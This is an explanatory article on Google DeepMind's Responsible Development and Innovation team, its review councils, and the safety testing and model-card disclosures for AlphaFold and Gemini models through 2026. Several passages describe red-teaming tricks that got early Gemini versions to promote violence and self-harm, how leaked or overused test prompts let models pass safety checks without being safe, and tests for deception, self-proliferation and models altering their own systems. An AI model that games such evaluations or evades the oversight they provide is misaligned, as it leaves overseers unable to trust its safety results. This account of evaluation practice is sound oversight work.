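# Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI) team

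## Origins, duties and people, 2017 to 2024

Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, created the Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI) team to assess its models and research projects for ethical and safety risks before release. ReDI's staff work with a model's developers, write down what could go wrong with it, organise tests and report the results to internal councils of senior managers. Google seldom mentions ReDI in public, and much of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements, staff biographies and one long letter to the British government.

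The letter dates from 27 October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Google DeepMind was one of six companies that published their safety policies for the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In its answer, Google DeepMind (2023) described a "dedicated Responsible Development and Innovation team" that checks whether a proposed new or updated model poses ethics and safety risks. If the model may pose such risks, ReDI and the developers carry out a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment. They identify the model's particular risks and benefits, analyse how these might arise and list the intended safeguards, then return to the assessment at later stages of development. For many assessments, the company also draws on its own ethics research and on outside experts. It consulted such experts before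 releasing the AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predicted protein structures.

A laboratory has good reasons to give part of its safety testing to people who do not build the models. Developers run safety tests throughout training and adjust the model until it scores well, after which the score may reveal little about how the model behaves outside the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Test questions can also leak into the training data, so a model may pass because it has already seen them. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, cited both problems as reasons for "arm's-length" testing, which uses prompts that the developers never see. Developers with a launch date also have an interest in the result.

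Weidinger and colleagues described Google DeepMind's own practice but did not name ReDI in their main text. *Gemini* (2023), the company's first technical report on its Gemini family of general-purpose models, does not name ReDI in the relevant passage either. It credits such tests to "a group outside of the model development team". It is an inference that ReDI was this group, or part of it, in 2023. The inference is much firmer for the summer of 2024, when the company advertised for someone to run these tests from within ReDI.

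### From a research unit to a review team

DeepMind's first ethics team had a different job from ReDI's. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) announced a research unit that would show AI developers how to "put ethics into practice" and prepare the public to anticipate and steer the technology's effects. The unit would conduct and fund interdisciplinary research, with advice from independent Fellows. IBTimes UK reported that DeepMind expected it to grow to 25 people within a year and start publishing in 2018. Legassick and Harding, who co-led the unit, did not claim that it had any say over which projects DeepMind pursued or released.

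DeepMind later described the unit in terms closer to ReDI's. *We want AI to benefit the world*, an undated page from its old website, gave the purpose of Ethics & Society as guiding "the responsible development and deployment of AI". Its ethicists and policy researchers worked closely with the AI research team to find ways to reduce risk. A separate Institutional Review Committee did the formal reviewing. It met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations, according to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). Two of the post's co-authors, Dawn Bloxwich and Lila Ibrahim, matter to the later history of ReDI. The post also makes heavy use of a company motto, "pioneering responsibly".

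By the following year the motto had become the name of a team. Google DeepMind's *Putting ethics into practice* (2023), a recruitment video of 21 November 2023, introduced "Dawn" as director of the Pioneering Responsibly team, with the task of making colleagues think about the unintended consequences of their work at every stage. The video's description gives only her first name, but she is evidently Bloxwich, whom CNBC later presented in a podcast as one of Google DeepMind's leaders, from Responsible Development and Innovation.

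Google DeepMind used the ReDI name in its letter to the British government less than four weeks before it published a video with the older name. It may have renamed the team during 2023, after filming the video, or one team may have been part of the other for a time. The company does not appear to have announced or explained the change. By the spring of 2024 it was using the new name in job advertisements.

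Pioneering Responsibly probably became ReDI, since Bloxwich led both. The evidence for a link back to Ethics & Society is much weaker. The two share a purpose, and the video's title repeats a phrase from the 2017 announcement, but no public account describes staff or duties passing from one to the other. It is safer to call Ethics & Society a forerunner than the same team under an earlier name.

### The councils that ReDI serves

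ReDI's main audience is the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, co-chair the council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. In 2023, the company described the other members as a rotating set of senior leaders from different teams and functions. The council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, which Google introduced in 2018. As of 2023, the principles listed seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and ruled out four kinds of work: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

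When the RSC reviews a model, it considers the Ethics and Safety Assessment alongside the test results, then makes recommendations on whether development or deployment should continue, and on what conditions. "Recommendations" is Google DeepMind's own word, and it suggests that the council is advisory. By early 2026, a separate Launch Review forum was responsible for approving releases. Because the council depends on the material it receives, ReDI has influence largely when preparing the assessment, through which risks it covers, how serious it makes them look, and which safeguards it proposes.

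The RSC is probably the Institutional Review Committee under a new name. In 2022 Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that the committee existed to help teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm", and the company now describes the RSC in the same words. In October 2023 it also claimed that the RSC had met regularly for more than five years, and the committee was the only review body it had publicly described in that time. In June 2023, TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety*, based on an interview with Ibrahim, still referred to an "internal review committee". If the two are the same body, the description of its members changed. In 2022 they were rotating experts, with machine learning researchers, ethicists and safety specialists sitting alongside engineers, security experts and policy staff. A year later they were senior leaders. Either the members had become more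 senior or the company had started to emphasize their rank over their expertise.

The council can also ask for new research. Weidinger and colleagues recount that its reviews of early models that handle images and video as well as text exposed a lack of good ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. Researchers responded by adopting some existing tests and building others. Google DeepMind also cited SynthID, its tool for watermarking AI-generated material, as an example of a safeguard that the council had helped bring about.

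A second body, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that would match people across most intellectual tasks. It is led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, and works closely with the RSC. The clearest evidence of ReDI's connection with the council is a job advertisement with a deadline of Monday 6 May, which places it in 2024. Google DeepMind wanted an AGI Safety Manager within ReDI to manage the council's operation and write the analyses and reports on which it would base decisions. The risks in question were misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), misuse by people, and "structural" risks, which arise from the way many actors and systems interact.

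The successful candidate would be the council's "first operational hire" and would help define its role and how it worked. So in the spring of 2024, some months after the first Gemini release, the company's senior body for extreme risk had no dedicated operational staff and was still settling its procedures. ReDI's part was to run the council and inform it. A separate group, the AGI Safety & Alignment team, did technical research on the same dangers. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described it as the company's main team for technical approaches to existential risk.

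### Duties in the job advertisements

Two more job advertisements describe the rest of ReDI's work. They are evidence of what the company wanted from its staff, which may differ from what the staff were later able to do, but they are far more specific than anything in the company's public reports.

In the summer of 2024 Google DeepMind sought a Head of Evaluations for ReDI, with applications due by 7 August. This person would lead a team of specialists, sit in ReDI's leadership group, and plan three lines of testing:

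- internal assurance evaluations, the arm's-length tests that inform a release decision
- external evaluations, for which ReDI would bring in outside organisations
- "policy-aligned" evaluations, which model teams could use during development to check their work against the company's safety policies

The head would also identify areas that lacked an adequate test and have new tests ready for upcoming releases. Other teams handled some subjects, such as autonomy (a model's ability to act by itself over long stretches) and cybersecurity, and the head would coordinate with them so that leaders received one overview of a model's safety. Applicants needed experience of matters such as child safety, privacy, discrimination and misinformation, which suggests that ReDI itself covered these. The head would share findings with model developers and with leaders at Google DeepMind and Google, and help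 ensure that the company kept its external commitments.

This arrangement suggests that the reviewers were not fully independent of the developers. The same manager would oversee tests that help developers improve a model and tests that judge the model afterwards. Combining them is sensible because both require the same expertise and policies. But the second kind of test is useful only if developers don't see its prompts, so the staff running it would have to keep the prompts from teammates who help the developers. Google DeepMind did not explain in the advertisement how it would ensure this.

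The other post, AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher, concerned risks for which the company did not yet have settled rules. In an undated advertisement, Google DeepMind listed persuasion, social intelligence, personalisation, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and robotics. The researcher would first study a risk through academic literature, industry reports and conversations with experts, then write guidelines or a policy on how a model should ideally behave. They would then turn that policy into standard training datasets and evaluation protocols, and help individual teams choose their own metrics and decide what would count as a significant result.

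In work on persuasion, for example, a researcher might begin by asking when a chatbot's attempt to change someone's mind becomes manipulation, and write a rule that draws the line. Developers could train the model on examples that follow the rule, and evaluators could write prompts designed to make the model break it. ReDI would contribute to the rule, the training material and the test, which helps keep them consistent. But if the rule omits some kind of manipulation, the test probably will too. This is one argument for the external evaluations in the Head of Evaluations' portfolio.

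None of the three advertisements gives a ReDI employee the power to stop a release. They describe the work in advisory terms, using the verbs "inform", "guide", "communicate" and "coordinate". The company asked that the Head of Evaluations have a "proven ability to engage with and influence" people from researchers up to senior leadership, which fits a team that relies on others to act on its results.

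### Leaders

Bloxwich has the clearest public tie to ReDI. She was director of Pioneering Responsibly in November 2023 and co-authored the April 2024 evaluation report by Weidinger and colleagues. The CNBC podcast that introduced her as a ReDI leader has no date in its published description, and it is unclear whether she still holds the post.

Suzan (Sam) Miller was governance director in ReDI, according to an undated Team4Tech biography, *Suzan (Sam) Miller*. She led its Emerging Impacts Team, which tries to predict what future models will be able to do so that the company can consider ethical questions early. She had previously been general counsel of Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm, and a vice president and corporate secretary of Intel. Her present position is uncertain.

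Ibrahim joined DeepMind in 2018 as its first chief operating officer. In that role she led governance and ethics, operations, policy, communications and personnel, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Lila Ibrahim*. If ReDI came under governance and ethics, as its work suggests, it reported to the operating side of the company and not to the research leaders whose models it assessed. Ibrahim has since left the post, and Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, reported that she had become chief AI readiness officer earlier that year. It is unclear whether she remained co-chair of the RSC.

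In November 2026 the company's website still listed King as vice president for responsibility and co-chair of the RSC. This is weak evidence that King's position was unchanged, because the same sentence listed Ibrahim under her old title.

### Google's other responsibility teams

Google had another group with a similar name, the Responsible Innovation team, or RESIN, which checked projects inside Google against the AI Principles, while ReDI worked within DeepMind. Google DeepMind's letter of October 2023 mentions both ReDI and a "central team" at Google, presumably RESIN, that carried out ethical reviews of new technologies before launch. In January 2024 Google restructured RESIN. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, which covers RESIN and not ReDI, reported that the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and that 90% of its staff moved to the trust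 and safety team in the global affairs division. The change left employees doubting Google's ability to develop AI responsibly.

A second reorganisation, in April 2024, did reach DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research, a separate division, would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Pichai did not mention ReDI or say whether the Google Research teams would join it. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google decided to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people in the opposite direction, out of DeepMind and into global affairs.

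In the same note, Pichai also moved Google Research's model-building teams into Google DeepMind, which concentrated the development of Google's large models in the laboratory where ReDI worked. ReDI could therefore expect to assess more models, and a wider variety of them. Within four months the company was advertising for a Head of Evaluations who could "scale evaluations work" and decide how much testing a new kind of model needed compared with an established one.

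## Pre-release review from AlphaFold to the first Gemini models, 2021 to 2024

DeepMind's best-documented early review concerned AlphaFold, its system for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Before releasing AlphaFold 2 in 2021, the company consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recount that DeepMind was initially cautious about accidental or deliberate harm. The specialists persuaded it that anyone hoping to do harm with proteins would still face many practical obstacles, and many of them argued for free access. They also persuaded DeepMind to include the predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence. These proved useful because low confidence is a good indicator that a protein has no fixed shape, as TNW reported. The Institutional Review Committee then endorsed open-source code and a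 free public database. Bloxwich co-wrote the account with Kavukcuoglu, but neither ReDI nor its predecessor appears in it as a team.

The company did name ReDI in its account of AlphaFold 3, which also covers DNA, RNA and many drug-like molecules. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) wrote that ReDI had carried out an Ethics and Safety Assessment with the AlphaFold team and outside experts. The RSC reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release, but the paper does not describe that feedback. Over the course of AlphaFold's development, the company had consulted more than 50 experts, including virologists and national security specialists. It concluded that the model brought no "material uplift" in risk over other readily available prediction tools. Those tools presumably included AlphaFold 2, so this standard makes a release easier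 to justify when an earlier model is already openly available.

Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 on a free web server for non-commercial research, with a limit of ten predictions a day. The server blocked a small number of viral protein sequences as an experiment in screening requests. Google DeepMind did not release the code, and Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in their letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that other scientists could not verify the published claims. They added that a peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper had repeatedly asked for the code without success. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of the month, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

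Biosecurity does not seem to explain the decision. The editor-in-chief of *Nature*, which published the paper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that biosecurity is one factor the journal considers when authors withhold code. But Griffin and colleagues never gave it as a reason, and John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly told journalists that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* pointed to commercial interests, particularly those of Isomorphic Labs, the company's drug-design spin-off. Google DeepMind responded to critics by promising an academic release within six months, and it followed through in November, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024).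 The server's filter does not apply to researchers who run the model on their own computers.

### Gemini Ultra: from impact assessment to development tests

Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, was harder to review than AlphaFold because it would answer almost any question from almost anyone. AlphaFold does one job, mostly for trained scientists, and its reviewers could compare its output with pathogen structures that were already public. Google described the Gemini Ultra review in its technical report on Gemini, which it later expanded with many more test results. Weidinger and colleagues explained the reasoning behind the review. Neither account attributes any of the steps to ReDI.

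The review began with an impact assessment, in which staff described the model's possible benefits and harms. They drew on academic research, similar exercises at other companies, conversations with experts and informal attempts to make the model misbehave. Their concerns ranged from factual errors and child safety to cyberattacks and biological threats, and they updated the assessment as the model developed. The assessment sounds much like the Ethics and Safety Assessment that ReDI conducts with developers, but Google gave it a different name and did not say who wrote it.

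The evaluators also paid particular attention to medicine, employment and current affairs, because experience with earlier models suggested that people would ask Gemini about them.

The next step was a safety policy, with rules on matters such as child safety, hate speech, harassment, factual accuracy and fairness. Developers trained the model to follow the rules, evaluators tested whether it did, and the company treated the results as a sign of whether the model was ready to launch. A written policy is necessary because people disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, explaining what a drug does is helpful, but recommending a dose without any basis may be dangerous, and two graders without a common rule could easily disagree about which answers between the two are acceptable.

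The Gemini team then ran development evaluations throughout training. It listed about 20 types of harm and collected requests likely to provoke each one, some written by policy experts and engineers and some generated by language models. When the model responded badly, the team produced better answers, trained the model on them and tested again. Google calls this "hill-climbing" because the aim is to steadily raise a score. The team also found that safety training on text alone did little to improve the model's responses to harmful requests that combined text with an image, so it built separate training data for those.

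### Assurance tests and hidden prompts

A group outside the development team ran the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or at another major milestone. It did not show the developers its prompts and gave them only general findings.

The prompts had to stay hidden because a model trained on them could pass the test without learning to refuse other dangerous requests. Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 requests for dangerous information. Its developers train it to refuse those 100, run the test again and get a perfect score. The model may have learned to recognise dangerous requests in general, or only the wording of these particular ones, in which case a user who phrases a request differently will get the dangerous answer. The developers can find out which only by testing the model on requests they haven't used. Leaked test questions have the same effect without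 anyone intending it, which is why Weidinger and colleagues describe benchmarks as having a limited "shelf-life".

Limiting the feedback also protects the hidden test. If the assurance group handed over every prompt the model failed, the developers would fix those cases, and the hidden test would become another development test. The group can instead tell developers, for example, that the model is weak on medical advice, one of the areas where Google thought its Gemini models had the most room to improve, and let them write their own prompts. But developers then get less help fixing problems when the launch is close.

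The hidden test was only partly independent of the development set, however. For text, staff collected seed requests, used a language model to generate prompts from them in 12 languages, and then split the prompts into a development set and an assurance set. They split the image prompts in the same way. An assurance set made like this can catch a model that has memorised the development prompts, but it is much less likely to catch a weakness that nobody thought of when writing the seeds, because neither set will contain prompts that test for it.

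### Red teams and outside testers

Red teaming is better at finding weaknesses of that sort, because a human tester can change tactics during a conversation. Google's red teamers played attackers of varying skill, from a determined amateur with a few hours to someone able to retrain the model. They found that simple tricks could make early versions of Gemini comply with requests to promote violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google said it used this finding to mitigate the problem in later models. In a second exercise, testers looked at whether the model's failures affected some demographic groups more than others. They found weaknesses in several policy areas even with mild attacks, and stronger attacks succeeded more often.

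Google also gave a few outside groups access to a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks. Their expertise included weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, bias and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). Google advised the groups on scope, but they designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. They could prompt the model and read its answers but had no access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

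Google kept its safety filters on for most of this work so that outside testers would see roughly what a user would see. It had left them off in its own content tests, which were meant to measure the model itself. The two sets of results are therefore hard to compare. If an outside group failed to get a harmful answer, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked an answer the model would have given.

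A further set of tests looked for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm:

| Ability | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Set hacking challenges and asked the models to spot security flaws in code | The models solved entry-level challenges, struggled with long ones and rarely identified flaws correctly |
| Persuasion and deception | Had the models talk one-to-one with human participants | Some successes, mixed results overall |
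| Self-proliferation | Gave AI agents tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving themselves | The agents were not close to succeeding at most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Gave the models opportunities to alter the systems they ran on | Without hints, the models generally did not notice the opportunities |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Had experts grade answers to adversarial questions, and set over 360 closed questions on chemical hazards | The models seemed unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophe |

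Google called these tests an early warning system. It ran them only on model versions with greater or new capabilities, but ran the safety policy tests on every version that went into its products.

### The council and the model card

The RSC commented on the impact assessments, policies, tests and safeguards. It also set specific targets for test results in important areas such as child safety. The council therefore helped decide in advance what a good result would be, which is a more active role than reading a finished file and making a recommendation.

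Before the first Gemini release, the council met to learn about the assurance evaluations so that its members would know how to interpret the results. Most of Google DeepMind's safety tests used some adversarial pressure, according to Weidinger and colleagues, but a few measured how often the model behaved unsafely in the kind of use that the company expected. A senior manager who did not know which kind of test had produced a failure rate could overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a model that fails 5% of the time against people trying hard to trick it may be safer than one that fails 1% of the time in ordinary use.

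The timing probably helped too, because a bad score is harder to explain away once people have agreed what it means. The briefing also gave whoever delivered it some influence over how the council understood the results. If ReDI gave the briefing, as the team's later duties suggest, it would have shaped the council's view of Gemini before there were any scores to discuss.

The council's earlier reviews had also prompted new bias tests for models that handle images and video. Evaluators found that Gemini was worse at recognising the contents of photographs from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. They also asked questions that a picture could not answer, such as how educated the person in it was. The models sometimes guessed, but they did not consistently guess more about one group than another. Older text-based tests would not have revealed either problem, and the models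 already scored close to 99% on most of them.

After the reviews, staff wrote an internal model card for each approved version of Gemini. Google published a card for Ultra as an appendix to its technical report, without explaining who had given the approval or whether the council had attached any conditions.

### The argument for holistic evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues drew on the experience with Gemini to argue that testing for familiar harms, such as bias and invasions of privacy, has much in common in practice with testing for emerging dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Many people treat these as separate subjects, and different research communities study them, but both need valid measurements, secure access for testers, and institutions that can act on the results. Gemini's own tests support this to some extent. Evaluators used multiple-choice questions to measure both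 stereotyping and knowledge of dangerous materials, and had people grade the model's longer answers in both areas.

The case for using the same tools and staff to test for bias and for dangerous capabilities is stronger than the case for treating the results in the same way. Evaluators testing for bias mostly want to know how often it appears across a large number of conversations, so a low average failure rate is reassuring. That rate is much less useful for biological weapons, where evaluators want to know whether the model can provide serious help at all, because a single success could be disastrous. Google DeepMind had a separate AGI Safety Council for extreme risks and a separate schedule for testing dangerous capabilities, which reflected this difference.

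The paper also argues for testing at several points in a model's life. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that people understand its effects only after it is in wide use. Testing during training leaves time to alter the model but gives only a rough idea of the harm it might do. Monitoring after launch gives a much better idea, but by then many people may depend on the product. A company therefore needs both, along with a check before release. If a team like ReDI assessed a model only at launch, it could no longer influence much of the design and would miss much of the harm that emerged later.

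Their most ambitious point is that testing a model alone doesn't show how it affects the people who use it. If a chatbot gives a false answer, the user may believe it, or may notice the mistake and look elsewhere, and this could vary between groups of users and between products. Finding out requires experiments with people, such as the persuasion studies on Gemini. Measuring effects on whole economies or societies requires other methods.

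Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini evaluators relied mainly on fixed sets of questions with automatic grading, partly because the company needed to do so much testing so quickly. Studies with people are slower, and an internal committee had to check that human testers would be trained, work limited hours and be able to withdraw from harmful material. The paper is better read as a statement of how they wanted evaluation to develop than as a description of how Google DeepMind decided that Ultra was safe.

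It also gives little evidence of whether the process worked. It contains no pass marks or release decisions, although the RSC had set targets. Readers cannot tell whether Ultra met the targets, or what the council would have done if Ultra had missed them. The technical report has more results, but for breaches of the safety policy it uses phrases such as "notable improvements" instead of giving failure rates. Neither document gives an example of a Gemini release that the council delayed or refused.

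All 19 of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were assessing their own employer. They described its internal institutions, including the RSC, as "invaluable", and thanked King, the council's co-chair, in the acknowledgements. They were open about gaps in the methods, such as the shortage of tests for media other than text, but less open about the company's decisions. They also called for outside scientists to scrutinise evaluation methods, which is difficult when the prompts must stay secret. They suggested, as one solution, giving third parties controlled access to the tests without showing the tests to developers.

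Weidinger and colleagues credited the work on Gemini only to "safety and responsibility teams", although Bloxwich was a co-author. A few weeks later, Bloxwich and other co-authors named ReDI as the team behind the AlphaFold 3 assessment. AlphaFold 3 is the only one of these releases for which the company directly credited ReDI with the review. For Gemini, the public accounts do not show which tests ReDI ran, if any, or what it told the council about them.

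## Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1: release decisions and late model cards, 2025 to early 2026

Google's description of how it reviews a Gemini model had changed little by 2025. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, people outside the development team still ran the assurance evaluations, and the RSC reviewed the results to inform release decisions. If a model had new abilities or performed much better than earlier ones, Google also brought in outside testers, including "a government body".

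The Gemini Team did not mention ReDI in this account, although ReDI's earlier duties suggest it was involved. In spring 2025, critics questioned whether Google had finished its testing before releasing its most capable model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

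On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had completed development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that a model card was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the statement in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish it when the model reached full production. She described such releases as a limited way to collect feedback. But TIME reported that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

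Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It ran to seven pages, mostly about training, hardware and benchmark scores. On safety, it had a small table of changes from an older model and a sentence reporting "low violation rates" in the assurance evaluations. It also listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, but gave no results.

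Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He said in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished but decided to withhold the results until every user had access. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said the model was still a preview and that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that specialised versions of a model, which can behave very differently from the original, would then get no report of their own.

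Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. If Google's statement of 2 April was accurate, the comparison is unfair, because the company tested the model before releasing it. Her other point, that responsible developers are open about what their systems can do, applies either way.

On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results, which partly answer Bankston's question about timing. The Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose severe risk if the company did nothing, and lower "alert thresholds" that give early warning. When a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the CCL. In its updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, Google wrote that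 tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

Google's own rules therefore allowed it to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before running the frontier tests, but it is unclear whether it did. Its statement of 2 April mentioned only development and assurance evaluations, and the updated card gives no dates for the frontier tests. The tests showed that the March version had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the CCL. Google's assumption held, but outsiders had to wait until a month after launch to learn the result.

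The preview period ended on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and the full technical report followed later that month. By then the public had been using some version of the model for about three months.

### Did the preview defence fit the commitments?

At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google committed to a G7 code of conduct under which companies publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

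The third set dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their safety commitments, but they could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

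The preview defence does not fit the White House promise, which applied to major public releases of sufficiently powerful models. Gemini 2.5 Pro met those conditions on any ordinary reading. The defence is slightly stronger under the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to test models "before deploying" them, because Google could argue that an experiment is not a deployment. But that argument is hard to make about a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

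Google could have argued more convincingly that none of these promises, as Nolan and Kahn quoted them, set a deadline. Read literally, they might still be met by a report three weeks or three months late. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a new model, and a promise to publish has little value if the company can choose any date, so Google was at best late. Its position was weakest on outside testing, because it did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had examined the model.

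### The parliamentarians' letter

The dispute reached the British parliament in July, when a member asked the government to assess Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers.

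On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from across the UK went further in an open letter organised by the activist group PauseAI UK. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose which governments and third parties tested each model, and when. They complained of a "minimal" model card but did not mention the 17 pages of results that Google had added in April or the technical report from June. These omissions made Google's record look worse than it was by then.

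*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) includes Google DeepMind's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". The company named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the AI Security Institute only after the release on 25 March. The institute therefore could not have influenced the original release decision. The RSC had to rely on the company's own evaluators, and perhaps on private testers, for that decision.

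### Safety results from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 without repeating the delay. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed the model card among the release documents in his launch-day post. Google also published a separate report on the frontier tests. In its *Progress Report* (2026) on its responsible AI work, Google named the same three private testers and said it had given the AI Security Institute early access, but it did not give the dates that the parliamentarians had asked for.

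Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) follow the format of the earlier cards. They report how often a model broke Google's safety policies in automated development tests, but only as a change from an older model. The table gives those changes in percentage points, where a minus sign means fewer violations.

| Model and document | Compared with | English or general text | Multiple languages | Text answers to images |
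|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March version, in the April card | 1.5 Pro | −3.6 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| 2.5 Pro, March version, in the May card | 1.5 Pro | −7.0 | −2.14 | −0.8 |
| 2.5 Pro, in the June technical report | 1.5 Pro | −0.9 | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |

The first two rows describe the same model version. Between April and May Google revised its tests, and the reported improvement on text nearly doubled while the improvement on images mostly disappeared. Google warns that results in different cards are not comparable, so readers cannot add up the changes to see how much safer Gemini has become since 2024.

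Google wrote that both 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro outperformed their predecessors "across both safety and tone", although two of the three safety measures got slightly worse each time. Staff who checked the flagged answers by hand found that nearly all were either false alarms or "not egregious", a term Google did not define in the cards. The Gemini Team was more specific about Gemini 2.5, reporting that the real failures mostly involved sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work such as historical fiction. The team had also tried to stop the models from refusing harmless requests, which it acknowledged could affect the safety scores.

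The larger problem is the lack of absolute violation rates. A fall of 10.4 points could mean that violations dropped from 11% to almost nothing, or from 50% to about 40%. Readers can work out only that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on at least 10.4% of the text test, and they do not know how hard the prompts were.

The June report does give absolute rates for automated red teaming, in which Gemini models try to provoke another Gemini model into breaking the rules. Other models score the answers, and the attacking models use the scores to improve their attacks. The violation rate for dangerous content fell from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for 2.5 Pro. These rates don't measure how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

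The Gemini Team gave no figures for the assurance evaluations, the tests most likely to involve ReDI. It reported that the Gemini 2.5 models broke content rules less often than earlier models in most media, but did relatively badly on images. Violations were slightly more common when testers could see the model's reasoning. The models made fewer unfounded guesses about people in photographs than Gemini 1.5 had, but were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin. Google reported the results to the RSC and passed the findings to the teams putting the models into products, which used them to plan safety filters.

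Within content safety, these documents mention a pass mark only for child safety. The April card did not mention one, and in May Google said only that the newer version had "similarly low violation rates". In June the Gemini Team wrote that the 2.5 models met or improved on "launch thresholds" developed by expert teams. Google later wrote that 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro both "satisfied required launch thresholds". It published neither the thresholds nor the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the requirement was, whether a model barely passed, or whether Google changed the threshold between releases.

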